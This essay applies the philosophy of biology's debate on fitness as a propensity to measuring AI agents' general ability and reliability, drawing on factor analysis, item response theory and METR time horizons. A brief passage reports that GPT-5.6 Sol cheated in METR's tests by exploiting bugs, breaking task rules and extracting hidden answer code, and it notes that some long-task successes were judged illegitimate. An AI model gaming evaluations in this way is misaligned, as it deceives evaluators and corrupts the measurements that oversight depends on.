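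In his forthcoming article *Much Ado about ‘N’othing*, Grant Ramsey answers another statisticalist argument, this one about population size. In some of biologists' equations, a type's fitness depends on the size of the population. Population size isn't a property of any one organism, so statisticalists have argued that fitness can't be an organism's propensity. Ramsey replies that these equations describe a type's share of the population, not its growth. If a jar holds 90 pennies and 10 dimes and we add one of each, the dimes go from 10% of the coins to 10.8%. Both kinds grew by one coin, and the dimes' share rose only because they were rarer.

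Rarity can also be a real cause of survival. Birds that hunt salamanders get better at spotting the common colour types, so they catch proportionally fewer of the rare ones.

Ramsey seems right about population size, though he acknowledges that statisticalists have other arguments. Walsh and colleagues point out that a fair coin and a biased one can both land heads five times in ten. They think that two populations could likewise contain exactly the same causes and still differ in fitness. This argument is less convincing, because even when the coins' results match, the physical difference that makes one of them biased remains.

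The two sides seem to be talking partly about different quantities. An organism's ability to survive and reproduce can be a cause, while the growth rate of a type can summarize the combined effects of many such abilities, inheritance and population structure. An AI agent's average test score is clearly a summary, like the growth rate. It is less clear whether agents also have a general ability that causes their scores.

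### Traits and individual organisms

In 2013, Sober took a position between the two camps, arguing that the fitness of a trait is not a propensity but that variation in fitness is. A trait's fitness is how well the organisms with that trait do on average, and the trait may not be what helps them. Suppose all the thick-furred animals in a herd have spots and none of the others do. Thick fur and spots then have the same fitness, even if only the fur keeps the animals alive. Sober still thinks differences in fitness between traits cause populations to change, which Walsh and colleagues deny.

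Sober doubts that the fitness of a single organism can be measured, and he shows that inferring it from a trait leads to absurd results. If 30% of pale moths survive to breed, for example, this method gives each pale moth a fitness of 0.3. Large pale moths would then be as fit as small pale ones, because both are pale, and as fit as large dark ones, because both are large. Small dark moths would be as fit as large dark ones, because both are dark. Every moth would be equally fit, and natural selection could not favour any colour or size.

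Pence and Ramsey defend the fitness of individual organisms in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (2013). They say that people usually use a trait's fitness to mean either the average fitness of the organisms that have the trait or a prediction of how common the trait will become. The prediction depends on the fitness of those organisms and on other factors, such as how reliably their offspring inherit the trait. In both cases the fitness of organisms is more basic than the trait's. In their 2015 reply to Sober, *Is Organismic Fitness at the Basis of Evolutionary Theory?*, they argue that the fitness of organisms underlies both the concept of fitness and its use in measuring evolution.

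Sober objects that their 2013 paper doesn't address the problem of measurement. Both sides could be right, since the biases of a thousand coins determine their average bias even if we can measure only the average.

Measurement is less of a problem for AI agents, but the example of the fur and the spots still applies. If the language models that write most confidently also had the most training in maths, confident models would do better on maths tests, but not because of their confidence. A high general score could likewise go along with success without causing it.

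### Scores that rise and fall together

If a general ability causes success at many kinds of task, agents with more of it should do better at all of them. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. He proposed that one general factor affects performance on every test, alongside abilities specific to each test.

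Factor analysis is the statistical method that grew out of this idea. It looks for a small number of unobserved quantities that would account for the correlations between tests. With a single factor F, the score on test j is

score on test j = aⱼ × F + (a part specific to test j)

where aⱼ, called the loading, says how strongly the test depends on the factor. If we put the factor and the scores on a standard scale, and the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72.

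Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. Variance measures how much the scores differ from each other. If four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the factor accounts for 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the variance in their scores, an average of 57.5%.

In 2023 David Ilić applied this to the scores of 1,232 language models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and reported a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance. The same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found a better fit with three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor and a narrower one that covered knowledge, reading and writing. These models were much weaker than today's,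 so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The share of variance that one general factor explains also depends on which models are in the sample, so a large share is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that each of two test scores is the sum of a general part and a specific part, and that the specific parts have a variance of 1. In a sample that runs from very weak to very strong models, the general part might have a variance of 9, and the correlation between the tests would be 9/10. In a sample of leading models, which are much closer in general strength, its variance might be 1, and the correlation would fall to 1/2 even though the tests work the same way. Many models are also closely related to each other, so a thousand models provide fewer than a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

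### Putting systems and tasks on one scale

Factor analysis usually starts from total scores. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, looks at individual questions, or "items". Its simplest version gives each system j an ability θⱼ and each item i a difficulty bᵢ, and says that the probability of success is

p = exp(θⱼ − bᵢ) / (1 + exp(θⱼ − bᵢ))

where exp(x) means e to the power x. This is the S-shaped curve σ again, applied to the gap between ability and difficulty. A system with an ability of 2 has a probability of e/(1 + e), or about 73%, of solving an item with a difficulty of 1. Its chance is 50% if the difficulty is 2 and about 27% if it is 3. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing.

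Statisticians estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of who solved what. This one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, makes the strong assumption that if one system has a better chance than another on any item, it has a better chance on every item. Agents A and B, from the earlier example of weighting coding against negotiation, violate this assumption. Agent B succeeds at 60% of both, so under the model the two are equally difficult if the tasks within each kind are alike. No single ability could then give agent A 90% at one and 30% at the other.

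Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, launched its Capabilities Index in 2025. The index applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks, with an extra number for how sharply each benchmark's scores rise with ability. It can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmarks in common. Epoch set the scale's zero and unit by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 150.

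A separate Epoch analysis from late 2025 found a second pattern in benchmark scores besides general strength. Some models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were better at working as agents than their general level suggested, but worse at vision and maths. A single number leaves out such differences, which matter when choosing a model for a particular job.

Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales preserve such differences, but we can't tell from a profile of 18 abilities alone whether those abilities have a common cause.

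### One factor without one cause

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can have exactly the correlations that Spearman's theory predicts even if there is no general ability. In his model, the mind contains very many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same elements.

Suppose that language models have 1,000 small skills, that each skill varies from model to model independently of the others, and that all of them vary equally. One test adds up 600 skills chosen at random, and another adds up 500. On average the tests share 300 skills, because half of the 600 will also be in the second test. The correlation is the number of shared skills divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

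300 / √(600 × 500) ≈ 0.55

More generally, if the tests draw on fractions p and q of all the skills, their expected correlation is √p × √q. In Spearman's theory, too, the correlation is a product of two loadings, one for each test. A factor analysis of many such tests would yield a single general factor, with loadings of about 0.77 and 0.71 for these two. The factor would be a real statistical pattern, but the only thing in a model that corresponded to it would be the total of the model's skills.

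It seems plausible that different mechanisms lie behind a language model's successes at different tasks. In the models that researchers have examined, even the ability to add numbers comes from several separate, flawed mechanisms, so it would be surprising if one mechanism lay behind coding, negotiation and translation.

Thomson assumed that the elements vary independently, which is probably false of language models, since more training tends to improve many skills at once. A shared cause like this can also produce a general factor. A rich country usually has better roads and better hospitals than a poor one because it has more money for both, but the roads and hospitals don't share a component that makes them good. Likewise, a large training budget could improve a thousand separate skills without creating a general one. Ilić's 2023 study fits this idea to some extent, since it found a correlation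 of 0.49 between a model's size and its general factor.

A general factor might partly measure how good models are at taking tests. Voudouris and colleagues point out that benchmark scores depend on incidental demands, such as following instructions and giving answers in a format that the marking software can read. A model that often puts its answers in the wrong format will lose marks in maths, law and biology alike. Familiarity with the test questions from training could also affect scores across subjects.

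### Objections to scores inferred from data

Voudouris and colleagues' charge of circularity applies to item response theory when researchers have no theory of what makes tasks difficult. A high difficulty b then means only that many systems failed the item, and a low ability θ means only that a system failed items that others solved.

They add that two items can have the same difficulty but require completely different skills. Since b isn't tied to any feature of an item that we can measure beforehand, we can't use the method to work out how to write a new item with a difficulty of, say, 3.

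It also can't easily extend to tasks that no human can solve or check, or to tasks too dangerous to set. We don't know how difficult such tasks are until systems have attempted them and someone has marked the results.

Voudouris and colleagues also object that a system's score depends on which other systems took the tests. Suppose a coding agent takes only a coding test and a negotiating agent takes only a negotiation test. Each solves half of its items, and the items within each test are equally difficult. To compare the agents, we need other systems that took both tests. If those systems solved 80% of the coding items and 50% of the negotiation items, the formula rates the coding items as 1.39 units easier, so the negotiating agent scores 1.39 units higher. If those percentages were reversed, the coding agent would score 1.39 units higher, even though neither agent had changed.

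If the one-parameter formula were exactly true, this could not happen, because the gap in difficulty between the tests would be the same for every system. The objection therefore matters most when systems have different strengths, as they seem to. A score that can change when only the other systems change may be useful, but it doesn't measure the agent alone, as a measure of the agent's disposition should.

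These are objections to inferring difficulty from results alone, and Voudouris and colleagues accept that item response theory can work well alongside a theory that predicts difficulty. In their example, from memory research, people try to remember a list while distracting items appear between its entries. Theory predicts that the task will be harder if the distractors are the list's own items in a different order, and easier if they are in the same order. Researchers can therefore say which version is harder before anyone takes the test, and link the difference to particular mechanisms of memory.

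The linear logistic test model, a version of item response theory, can make predictions about untried tasks. It calculates an item's difficulty from the item's features, for example by adding a fixed amount for each extra step in a problem. For long additions, one such feature could be the number of close carries. Suitable features are harder to identify for negotiation, and it is harder still to find features that would put negotiation and coding on the same scale.

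### Evidence that could separate a cause from a summary

One test is to predict success on a kind of task that did not contribute to the score. In a simple version that Sober describes, a researcher sorts songbirds into eleven groups by number of feathers, from 2,000–2,099 up to 3,000–3,099, and records how many in each group survive the year. The middle group has only one bird, too few to estimate a survival rate from. But if the rates for the other ten groups lie close to a straight line, the researcher can use the line to estimate the missing rate.

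This works because the groups can be ordered by feather count. Kinds of work have no such order, so a prediction about negotiation would have to come from the general score. We could calculate each agent's score from coding, translation and other tasks, and test how well it predicts success at negotiation. We could then compare this with a prediction from only the most similar tasks, such as writing persuasive letters. If the general score added nothing to that prediction, we would have little reason to think that a general ability helps agents to negotiate.

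Success on this test would rule out the possibility that the score is only a record of past results, like the average of someone's height and savings, but it would not show that the score reflects a single cause. If negotiation draws on the same pool of small skills as the other tasks, Thomson's model predicts that agents with high totals will tend to negotiate well even without a single cause.

Researchers could test whether there is a single cause by trying to change it. They could give one of two copies of an agent extra training in maths. If this strengthens a general ability, the trained copy should improve on every test, with the biggest gains on those that depend most on the general factor. If Thomson is right, it should improve only on tests that use the skills it practised.

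However, extra maths training might make the agent better at following instructions, which would raise its scores on many tests without any change in general ability. Researchers could check for this by training a third copy only to follow instructions and seeing whether its scores rise as much. Intervening on the network itself would be more precise than training, but nobody seems to have identified a part of a network that we could call its general ability.

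Even if no such part exists, general competence could still be a propensity. A bird's fitness depends on its eyesight, feathers, immune system and much else rather than on any single part, but the bird still has a definite probability of leaving five offspring in its valley. An agent with ten thousand unrelated skills would likewise have a definite probability of succeeding on a task drawn from a stated mix of tasks. But we couldn't assume that training it on one kind of task would help with the rest, or that a high score on a few kinds of task would carry over to a very different one.

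## Why average success is not enough

An agent's probability of success on a task from a stated mix is an average, and two agents with the same average can perform very differently. Philosophers of biology ran into this problem with the expected number of offspring. Ten years after Mills and Beatty proposed the propensity interpretation, they turned critics of that way of measuring the propensity. (Mills by then published as Susan Finsen.)

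Brandon gave a simple example in 1990, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. Organism *a* has two offspring every year, while organism *b* has one in odd-numbered years and three in even-numbered ones. Suppose that each parent dies after breeding and its offspring follow the same pattern. Both lines then average two offspring per parent, but after ten years *a* has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants and *b* has only 1⁵ × 3⁵ = 243. (The encyclopedia gives *a* 512, which is the figure after nine years.)

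When growth multiplies, the geometric mean determines long-run growth. It is the nth root of the product of n numbers. For *b* it is √(1 × 3), or about 1.73, while the ordinary arithmetic mean is 2. The geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean unless all the numbers are equal, so variation from year to year slows growth.

*The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober, 2001) describes a more striking case from a 1969 paper by the biologists Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen. Each year a population has a 90% chance of growing by 10% and a 10% chance of shrinking by 70%. Its expected growth is 2% a year, but the geometric mean of its yearly growth factors is 0.966, so it will almost certainly die out. In a century with ninety good years and ten bad ones, 1,000 animals shrink to about 31. The expected number after a century is still over 7,000, because a few very lucky populations become enormous.

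### Variance and skew

Philosophers call this difficulty for the expected-offspring formula the moments problem, after the statistical term for quantities that describe a distribution's shape, such as the mean, the variance and the skew. In the 1970s the biologist John Gillespie worked out how much variance reduces the fitness of a type of organism. The reduction depends on whether bad luck affects every member of the type at once.

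Sober illustrates this with very small populations. Suppose a herd has two animals of type A, which always have two offspring each, and two of type B. In any generation the B animals either all have three offspring or all have one, with equal chances. The next generation will contain four A animals and either six B animals or two. The expected number of B animals is four, the same as for A, but their expected share of the herd is only (6/10 + 2/6)/2, or 46.7%. For variation of this kind, between generations, Gillespie's measure of fitness is the geometric mean, which is roughly

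mean − σ²/2

where σ² is the variance. The approximation works when the mean is close to 1, as it is in a population of stable size. For larger means, dividing the variance by twice the mean is more accurate. Type B has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so this gives 1.75, close to the true 1.73.

Now replace the B animals with two of type C, each of which tosses its own coin to decide whether it has one offspring or three. The next generation will contain two, four, four or six C animals, with equal chances. Their expected share is 48.3%, so they lose less ground than type B did. For variation within a generation, Gillespie's approximation is

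mean − σ²/N

where N is the size of the whole population. In a herd of 10,000, the correction for type C is only 0.0001, because the lucky and unlucky animals almost cancel out.

Spreading the risk still helps when numbers are small. In one of Gillespie's examples, each nest a bird builds has a 10% chance of escaping predators. The bird can lay ten eggs in one nest or five in each of two. Either way, one chick survives on average, but the bird loses everything 90% of the time with one nest and 81% of the time with two.

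The encyclopedia adds that *b* would also fall behind if its offspring varied between one and three by location instead of by year. This seems wrong for a large population that spreads evenly over both locations every year. Half the parents would have one offspring and half would have three, so the population would double each year, just as *a* does.

Beatty and Finsen pointed out that skew, where a distribution has a longer tail on one side, can matter too. Suppose one plant averages 1.5 offspring in four years out of five and 4 in the fifth, while a rival averages 2.5 in four years out of five and none in the fifth. Both have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. But the first plant has a geometric mean of about 1.83, while its rival's is 0, because a single year without offspring ends the line.

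However, according to the encyclopedia, Ekbohm, Fagerström and Ågren showed in 1979 that selection sometimes favours higher variance when average fitness is low.

### Brandon's correction

Brandon responded in 1990 by subtracting a term from the expected number of offspring:

A*(O,E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) × Qᵢ − f(E, σ²)

The new term, f(E, σ²), depends on the variance and on the pattern of variation in the environment. Brandon called it a "dummy function" because biologists can specify it only after examining a particular case. For type B it would be roughly σ²/2, and for type C roughly σ²/N.

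The usual complaint is that Brandon's equation is only a schema for a definition. According to the encyclopedia, f would also have to cover skew and an indefinite number of other factors. Whenever organisms evolve a better way to reproduce, their competitors can evolve a way to counter it, so nobody can list in advance everything that will affect success. On this view, the equation stands for an endless set of formulas for measuring fitness in particular cases, none of which defines fitness.

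Pence and Ramsey add that the principle of natural selection, that fitter organisms will probably leave more offspring, is meant to hold for every evolving population. "Fitter" must therefore mean the same thing in all of them, and an endless list of formulas doesn't give it a common meaning.

The complaint seems fair if Brandon's equation is meant as a definition, but it is weaker if the equation is meant as advice to biologists, who do have to know how a population varies before they can predict how it will change.

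### The propensity and the formula

The moments problem looks less serious for the propensity interpretation once we separate a propensity from its average. Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020), in *Taming fitness*, compare two dice. A fair die has an average score of 3.5, and so does a loaded die that lands only on 1 and 6, each half the time. If you need a 6 to win a game, the loaded die triples your chance of winning, but it is also three times as likely to land on 1. The dice have different propensities even though their averages are the same.

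If we count heads as 1 and tails as 0, an average of 0.5 fixes the probabilities of both results of a coin toss. Doulcier and colleagues point out that this works because a toss has only two possible results, whereas an organism can have any number of offspring. An agent's success rate is enough to describe its chances on a single pass-or-fail task, as with a coin toss, but it doesn't determine whether failures over a hundred tasks come one at a time or all together.

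Pence and Ramsey therefore reply that the counterexamples refute a formula but not the propensity interpretation. The formula reduces an organism's probabilities of leaving different numbers of descendants to a single number, and if it does this badly, that is no evidence that the probabilities are unreal. In one of their examples, an organism and all its descendants always have one offspring each, while a rival and all its descendants each have either none or two, with equal chances. Both organisms have an expected number of offspring of 1, but the rival's line has only about a 14% chance of lasting ten generations. That chance follows from the probabilities that the interpretation takes as basic.

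A supporter of the propensity interpretation could leave the mathematics to biologists. Pence and Ramsey instead look for a better formula, and propose one that covers an organism's descendants into the indefinite future.

Sober has no objection to calling a geometric mean a propensity, but he thinks one of Gillespie's results is harder to reconcile with the view that fitness is a propensity. Gillespie's correction for variation within a generation contains N, the population size. In the herd example, the four animals might stand in the four corners of a large pasture and never affect each other, yet type C's fitness would still depend on how many of them there were. Sober compares this to subtracting σ²/N from a coin's probability of landing heads, where N is the number of coins in some collection. The result would not describe a propensity of the coin. He concludes that when variation occurs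 within generations, fitness is not a propensity of the organism.

Ramsey's reply to the statisticalists about population size also applies here, because population size, N, matters only when we predict each type's share of the population. The expected number of C animals is four, whatever the variance or herd size. So the organism's probabilities of leaving offspring can be its own propensity even if its corrected fitness value isn't. Likewise, an AI agent's probabilities of success can belong to the agent and its environment, even though the best single number for summarizing them depends on what someone wants to predict.

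### When results multiply

The importance of variance for an AI agent depends on how the results of its tasks combine. Suppose an agent checks 10,000 invoices a month and gets each one right with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. If every correct check is worth a dollar, the agent will earn close to $9,000 almost every month (the standard deviation is $30). For this work, the company needs to know little besides the average.

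The outcome is different if an agent manages a fund and reinvests all the proceeds. Say a cautious agent multiplies the fund by 1.1 in every round, while a bold agent multiplies it by either 1.6 or 0.7, with equal chances. The bold agent has the higher arithmetic mean, 1.15, but its geometric mean is only √(1.6 × 0.7), or about 1.06. After 100 rounds, the cautious agent has multiplied the fund by about 13,800. The bold agent has multiplied it by about 289 if it won half the rounds. To finish ahead, it must win at least 55 rounds, which has a probability of about 18%.

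An owner who cares only about the expected sum should still choose the bold agent, whose expected result is over a million times the original fund because of a small chance of an enormous gain. Sober compares cases like this to the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each further toss. The expected prize is infinite, but few people would pay more than about $10 to play, and Sober suspects that they are thinking about what will probably happen. The geometric mean describes what will probably happen to the fund, but it doesn't settle whether that is what the owner should care about.

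Results also multiply when one mistake ruins a whole project, and in that case an agent completes more projects if its mistakes fall in the same ones. If a project has twenty steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it completes only 36% of projects. Another agent might also get 95% of steps right but complete 95% of projects, because it misunderstands the instructions for one project out of twenty, gets every step of that project wrong, and makes no mistakes in the rest.

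### When copies fail together

For many other jobs, failures that happen at the same time are much worse. Suppose a hospital uses 100 copies of one agent to schedule treatment, and each copy has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The staff can cover for at most five failed copies. The table compares copies that fail independently with copies that all fail on the same days.

| | Independent failures | Simultaneous failures |
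|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fail | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that more than five fail | 0.05% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The average failure rate is 1% in both cases, but the hospital faces a day it can't cope with about every five years if the copies fail independently, and about every hundred days if they fail together. Testing one copy for a long time would show the same 1% rate either way. Telling the cases apart would require testing many copies at once under the same conditions.

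Gillespie's distinction applies here almost unchanged. Copies that fail independently resemble type C animals, which each toss their own coin, and copies that fail together resemble type B. In the fund example, if the owner splits the money equally between two bold agents before every round, and they win and lose independently, the geometric mean rises from 1.06 to 1.103, just above the cautious agent's 1.1. With four such agents it rises to 1.127. But if all the agents win and lose in the same rounds, splitting the money does not raise the mean.

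AI agents may well behave more like type B than animals usually do. Members of a species differ in their genes, so a disease that kills some often spares others. Copies of an agent have the same trained network, so a document that misleads one will probably mislead the rest. Using agents from several developers should help, though perhaps not much if the agents learned from similar data.

### Repeated runs

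Repeated runs of one agent on the same task give some evidence about how correlated its failures are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, normally gives an agent six separate attempts at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

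GPT-5 succeeded on roughly 50% of its attempts overall, but at least one of its six attempts succeeded on only about two thirds of the tasks. If every attempt had had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded on 98% of the tasks, and all six on only one task in 64. The overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to GPT-5's performance on most of the individual tasks.

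An agent's average success rate isn't enough to tell whether running it many times and keeping the best result will help. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can ignore failed attempts, so an agent with an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt at a problem would be very useful. It would find a proof within 100 attempts 99.4% of the time. An agent that always solves 5% of problems and never solves the others has the same average, but running it 100 times is no better than running it once.

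### Time horizons

METR summarizes an agent's reliability by the length of the tasks it can complete. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times their successful attempts took. It then fits a curve to the agent's results, which shows how the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, however long the agent takes.

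The curve is a version of the function that Voudouris and colleagues recommend, with human working time as the task feature. Two points on it are more informative than a single success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column is the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
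| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

The two horizons can rank agents differently. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. A company might prefer Claude if it can check results and discard failures, and Gemini otherwise. These estimates are very uncertain, however. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and the two models' intervals overlap at both levels of reliability. Metavert reports that the 50% horizon has been doubling about every four months. METR finds very similar trends for the 80% horizon, so the gap between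 the two horizons doesn't seem to be closing.

The table leaves out the newest models, partly because the test can no longer measure them well. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and according to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long.

Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the instructions ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 11.3 hours when counting cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when discarding them, and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Cheating is an inclination, so the model's score depends both on its capabilities and on how the evaluator separates inclinations from capabilities.

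In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A long time horizon in coding therefore doesn't imply a long one in other kinds of work.

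### A constant risk of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model that would connect the 50% horizon to every other level of reliability. It assumes that an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake for every minute of work that a task would take a person. This is called a constant hazard, and success then declines with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

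P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. An agent with a horizon of six hours would complete half of all six-hour tasks, a quarter of twelve-hour tasks and an eighth of eighteen-hour tasks. The formula gives a success rate of 80% when t/T is log₂(1/0.8), so the 80% horizon should always be about 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For the agent with the six-hour horizon, that is a little under two hours. Its 99% horizon would be about five minutes.

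The model is plausible if a long task is a chain of short steps and the agent can't recover from a mistake in any step. It applies only to tasks whose parts depend on each other. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a mistake in one doesn't affect the rest.

The measured ratios range from 0.10 to 0.23, all below 0.32, so success falls off more gradually than the model predicts. Real agents fail more often on short tasks and succeed more often on long ones than an agent with the same 50% horizon and a constant hazard. On a curve of METR's type with a ratio of 1/6, an agent still succeeds at about 25% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, while a constant hazard would give 6%. The shape of METR's curve doesn't seem to explain the discrepancy, because a curve of that type with the same steepness at its midpoint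 as Ord's would have a ratio of about 0.37, even further from the measurements.

More likely, tasks of equal length differ in how risky they are for an agent. Suppose Ord's model is exactly right for every task, but the agent has a 50% horizon of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The agent fails many of the risky tasks even when they are short, and most of its successes on long tasks come from the safe ones. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, since it nearly always passed some tasks and nearly always failed others of similar length.

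Part of the gap may also come from cheating that METR did not detect. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. If the reviewers missed others, those would lengthen the 50% horizon more than the 80% horizon.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found another departure from a constant hazard. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds at 90% of two-minute tasks should succeed at only about 21% (0.9¹⁵) of 30-minute tasks. Outside this range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Moving an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,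 though both are tenfold increases.

Errors in the human times probably affect the ratios less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But if all the true times were 2.3 times as long, both horizons would be too, so their ratio would not change.

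None of this establishes how an agent performs at the very high reliability that matters when nobody checks its work. The agent with a six-hour horizon has a 99% horizon of five minutes under a constant hazard, but about one minute on a curve of METR's type with a ratio of 1/6. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 attempts without a failure. Those attempts would have to be on different tasks, since repeated attempts at the same task often have the same result.

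## How far ahead the measure must look

Evaluators usually score a task when the agent stops work, so they miss anything that goes wrong later. Biologists who count only an organism's immediate offspring have the same problem. Pence and Ramsey give the example of a fruit fly mutation called "grandchildless", which doesn't affect how many offspring a fly has but makes all of them sterile.

### Delayed effects and early breeding

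Counting grandoffspring would solve the problem for these flies. But in other species some mutations cause sterility only after dozens of generations, and evolution could lengthen the delay, so no fixed number of generations is certain to be enough.

Another idea is to keep counting offspring but leave out the sterile ones. Pence and Ramsey object that this implicitly looks two generations ahead, since the only reason to leave out sterile offspring is that they will produce no grandoffspring. Fertility also comes in degrees, so we would have to weight each offspring by how well it is likely to reproduce. That weight is the offspring's own fitness, so the definition becomes circular.

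The sex of offspring raises the same difficulty. Sober compares a female that has five sons and five daughters with one that has ten daughters. Both have ten offspring, but they may have very different numbers of grandoffspring. If the next generation of 200 females and 100 males produces 600 young, each female has three on average and each male has six, because every animal has one mother and one father. The first female can then expect 45 grandoffspring and the second only 30. Sober concludes that there is no limit, in principle, on how many generations a measure of fitness may have to cover.

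An organism's fitness depends on when it reproduces as well as on how many offspring it has. Suppose two organisms each have two offspring and then die, but one breeds at age five and the other at ten. If their descendants do the same, the early breeder's line has 1,024 members after fifty years and the late breeder's has 32. Comparing the lines generation by generation would not show this difference, because both double each generation. Pence and Ramsey therefore measure fitness over time rather than over generations.

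Early breeding is not always an advantage, though. If members of both lines left only half an offspring each on average, the early breeder's line would shrink twice as fast. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues give a related example in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*. Organisms give birth at a rate *b* and die at a rate *d*. The expected number of offspring in a lifetime is *b*/*d*, but the line grows at the rate *b* − *d*. With *b* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, each organism has two offspring on average and the growth rate is 0.1. Doubling both rates leaves the number of offspring at two but doubles the growth rate. After a disaster kills most of a population, the type with the higher birth and death rates recovers sooner.

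### A formula for the long run

Pence and Ramsey's proposal covers both delay and timing. They define the fitness of an organism as

F = exp[ lim (t → ∞) of (1/t) × ∫ Pr(ω) × ln φ(ω, t) dω ]

Each ω is one possible complete history of the organism's descendants. In one history the organism dies young, and in another it has three offspring, two of which breed. Pr(ω) is the probability of history ω, and φ(ω, t) is the number of descendants alive at time t if that history occurs. The integral is a weighted average over all possible histories, which are too numerous for an ordinary sum.

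Because growth is multiplicative, the formula averages the logarithm of the number of descendants, which gives the same result as a geometric mean. Dividing by t turns the size of the lineage into a growth rate. The limit extends the calculation over an unlimited future, so it includes every delayed effect. Finally, exp reverses the logarithm.

For example, a line that is certain to double every year has 2ᵗ members after t years. Taking the logarithm gives t × ln 2, dividing by t gives ln 2, and applying exp gives 2. F is therefore the factor by which the line grows each year in the long run. F is about 1.149 for the organisms that breed at five and about 1.072 for those that breed at ten.

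Pence and Ramsey used the growth rate rather than the expected number of descendants in the infinite future, because that number may be zero for every organism or may never settle on a value. The growth rate is less prone to these problems, and biologists had already used it for populations. In 1985 Joel Cohen and C.C. Heyde applied it to striped bass in the Potomac River and found that it gave an accurate figure for average growth.

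The formula is also meant to solve the moments problem by favouring the organism that always has exactly one offspring over its rival, which has none or two with equal probability. The first organism's line always has one member, and since ln 1 is 0, F is exp(0), or 1. The rival's line is almost certain to die out eventually, so Pence and Ramsey conclude that the first organism is fitter.

The conclusion seems right, but the formula doesn't support it well. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if a line has any chance of having died out by time t, the average logarithm is minus infinity and F is zero. The rival therefore scores zero, but so does every real organism, because each has some chance of dying before it breeds.

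### The three conditions

Pence and Ramsey need three conditions to guarantee that the limit exists. The first, demographic weak ergodicity, is meant to deal with extinction by ensuring that the line always has some chance of surviving. They accept that this assumption is unrealistic but say it is common in mathematical work on populations. One repair they suggest is to treat a population as extinct when it falls below some small number.

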